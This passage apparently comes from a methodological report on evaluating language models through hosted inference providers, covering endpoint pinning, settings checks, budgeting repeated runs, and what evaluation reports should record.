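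*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of evaluation results, converted more than 200,000 results from papers, leaderboards and test logs into a common format. The service that ran the model is also missing or unknown in over 98% of these results, and only 30 list OpenRouter. About 71% of the collection came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers, so some details may have been lost in extraction. But even when each of the 31 source formats counts equally, the service is known for an average of only 27% of results, and the temperature for 23%.

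### Checks before the main run

The evaluator should first pin the endpoint. OpenRouter's documentation gives three settings for this: `order` with a single entry, `allow_fallbacks` set to false and `require_parameters` set to true. The entry should be a full address such as `deepinfra/fp8`, not just the provider's name. If the provider then goes down, the evaluator will notice that the run has stopped, but might never notice if it had switched to another provider and produced a mixed score.

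Next, the evaluator can check whether the endpoint applies the settings. Ten answers at low reasoning effort and ten at high effort should differ clearly in their number of reasoning tokens. At the earlier figures of \$2.50 per million output tokens and 20,000 tokens per answer, the 20 answers cost \$1. To check the output limit, the evaluator can ask for a list longer than the longest answer the test needs and see where the output stops. To check temperature, they can request the first line of a story ten times at zero and ten times at one. The lines should be nearly identical at zero and vary at one.

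Evaluators also need to check their own software. Epoch AI compared four packages that run GPQA Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, so two groups that used the defaults may have run different tests. The request format can matter even more. Epoch AI cites MiniMax's report of a 23-point difference on tau-bench between MiniMax's own format and the standard one. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format.

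The evaluator should then try to reproduce a known score. GPQA Diamond suits this because, according to Epoch AI, developers' scores on it match independent results. With the variances from the earlier examples, one run should land within 3.4 points of a well-measured score 95% of the time, and the average of two runs within 2.4. The evaluator should decide in advance what margin to accept and how many providers to try, since one of several may match by luck. A match on GPQA Diamond is little evidence that a provider handles tool calls correctly, so before running an agent benchmark, the evaluator should also reproduce a known tool-calling score. If someone has published reference answers, the evaluator can also run a statistical identity test.

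### During the run

The evaluator needs to count requests that returned no usable answer separately from right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 760 of 1,000 questions right and 190 wrong, and 50 requests still fail after retries. If every question had been answered, the score would lie between 76% and 81%. That range is too wide to support a claim that the model leads another by two points, so the evaluator would need to fix the failures before making one.

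Evaluators usually rerun failed requests. McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which a single call to the model exceeded 90 minutes. Rerunning works well after an outage, but it can bias the score when long answers cause the failures, because only the shorter attempts are kept. Reporting the number of reruns lets readers judge how large the bias could be.

Repeated runs can't reveal a fault that affects every run, so the evaluator also needs a second provider or a self-hosted copy. UK AISI's Inspect software can run the same test on either, so the extra work is mostly setting up the copy. Scores from two providers can still match because the providers share a fault, such as the invalid tool calls that both vLLM and SGLang produced with Kimi K2.

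Higton and colleagues recommend reporting raw responses with all available metadata. Each saved response should have its date and time, provider, status code, token counts and the reason the output stopped. Storage is not an obstacle, since five thousand long answers take up roughly 400 megabytes.

Raw responses can also expose errors in published scores. Batzner and colleagues reran tests from HELM, a public evaluation project, on three models. On one reasoning test, HELM's official records for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. Without the saved text, Pythia would have looked incapable of the task. The new run produced real answers with low scores.

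### Dividing \$300

Suppose a small academic group has \$300 and a bank of 2,500 exam questions. Each answer costs about five cents, and the model gets about 80% right. The group spends \$1 checking the settings and \$20 on two runs of GPQA Diamond, and keeps \$29 for reruns. The remaining \$250 buys 5,000 answers, which the group could divide in several ways:

| Division | 95% margin on the score | Claim it supports |
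| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 questions, two runs at one provider | ±1.4 points | How this endpoint does on questions of this kind |
| 250 questions, 20 runs at one provider | ±4.0 points | How this endpoint does on these 250 questions, to within 0.7 points |
| 2,500 questions, one run at each of two providers | ±1.6 points at each | How each endpoint does, and whether they differ by about two points or more |
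| 2,500 questions, one run at one provider, with 500 repeated on a rented server | ±1.6 points | How the endpoint does, and whether it falls about four points or more short of the published weights |

The two-point and four-point figures are the gaps that the group would have an 80% chance of detecting.

Twenty runs of 250 questions are a poor way to measure a model's general ability, but they are useful for monitoring an endpoint. If the group repeated the same test in three months, it could detect a change of about 1.4 points in the endpoint's score.

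Running a test once at each of two providers is usually better than running it twice at one. It costs the same, and if the endpoints agree, the average of their scores is as precise as the average of two runs at one provider. If they disagree, the evaluator has found a problem that a second run at the first provider would have missed. The main drawback is that a second company sees the questions, which matters if they are private.

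Renting a server is the only option in the table that compares the endpoint with the published weights. At \$32 an hour for eight GPUs, an hour of setup and 26 minutes of answers cost about \$46. The hosted run costs \$125, and the \$79 difference would pay for about two and a half more hours if the first launch fails. A group without an experienced engineer could easily use up that time, and should probably choose a second provider instead.

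An agent benchmark would use up the whole budget in one pass. At DeepSeek's April prices for V4 Pro, \$250 pays for all 500 tasks in the earlier example if the history the agent resends comes from the provider's cache, but for only about 70 tasks without caching. For an agent that solves 80% of the tasks, the margin is ±3.5 points with the cache and ±9.4 without it. Pinning preserves the cache discount, so it also makes the test more precise. The group would have no money left to test a second provider, so it should describe the result as the score of one endpoint with one set of agent software on given dates.

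### What a report should state

Pape and colleagues recommend that evaluators using a provider report its name, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting sent, and any version information the service returns. For a router, they add the routing rules, the provider that handled each request, and whether retries or backups were on. They also want scores for individual questions, so others can compare two models question by question.

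The table compares these and other useful details with the fields in the Every Eval Ever format and the settings that Artificial Analysis publishes for its six reference copies:

| Detail | Every Eval Ever | Reference copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and exact weights | Model name and developer | Model name, plus the exact revision for three |
| Provider or router | One field for the service | Not needed |
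| Engine and version | Yes | Yes, with the software image |
| Hardware and precision | Only as extra details | Yes |
| Tool-call and reasoning parsers | Only as extra details | Yes |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | Yes | Listed for two, general rules for the rest |
| Date of the run | Yes, separate from the date of the record | Yes |
| Repeats and uncertainty | Yes | Yes |
| Individual responses | Optional companion file | Not part of the settings |

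Artificial Analysis' list is the better template for a self-hosted test. Its entry for Muse Spark Open includes a fix to the tool-call parser that anyone rebuilding that copy of the model would need. Evaluators who use a hosted endpoint can't fill in most of the items on the list, and should mark the missing ones "unknown" instead of leaving them out.

Every Eval Ever suits hosted tests better, but it has only one field for the service. If a contributor enters "OpenRouter" there, readers can't tell which company ran the model unless the contributor names it elsewhere. The format takes little effort to use because Batzner and colleagues provide software that converts Inspect's logs to it and keeps token counts, stop reasons and errors when the logs include them.

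Evaluators should also report how many providers they tried, how close each came to the known score, and who paid for the test, although neither format has a set place for these details. Readers have good reason to trust a match less if it came only after three other providers failed to match.

### Shifting the work to developers and providers

Developers could publish reference outputs along with the weights. Generating ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, at 2,000 tokens per answer, would cost about \$50 at the average hosted price. Moonshot's tool-call test comes close to this. Outside researchers can do it too, as Gao and colleagues showed by releasing a million answers.

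The main objection is that a developer's outputs may come from a better service than the weights alone can provide, as with Moonshot's tool calls. Developers could avoid this by generating the outputs with the published weights on a public engine and listing the settings, as Artificial Analysis does for its copies. Keeping some prompts private would make it harder for a provider to prepare for the test.

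Providers could make their versions visible or keep them fixed. Pape and colleagues propose that every response include a fingerprint that changes whenever the provider changes its system. OpenAI already returns one for its own models. According to tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Provider Treated as a Hint, Not a Contract* (2026), OpenAI promises only that outputs "will mostly be identical" when the fingerprint, seed and settings all match. A fingerprint would require very little from a provider, but customers would have to trust the provider to update it with every system change.

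An evaluator who notices a new fingerprint still can't go back to the old version unless the provider keeps it running, which costs about \$23,000 a month for eight GPUs at the rent used here. Few customers would pay for it, and the provider would have to keep old bugs and security flaws in service. Pape and colleagues also ask for a slower mode that gives the same answer every time. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, such a mode took 62% longer. If prices rose in proportion, eight runs of GPQA Diamond would cost \$128 instead of \$79.

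Evaluators could also share computing power. The US National AI Research Resource pilot and EuroHPC already offer this, though a research group would probably wait too long for access to test a model in its launch week. Alternatively, 20 groups could rent one eight-GPU server for a week after a major release, at about \$270 each. If they kept it busy, each would get about 9,700 long answers, compared with 5,400 for the same money from a provider. The main objection is that one outdated template on the shared server would distort all 20 groups' results, so someone would have to check the setup first.

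Sharing results costs even less. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while anyone can reuse the results for free. But if a fault in the inference service distorted a score, anyone who reuses that score repeats the error, and for nearly all the scores in the collection, nobody can look up which service was used.
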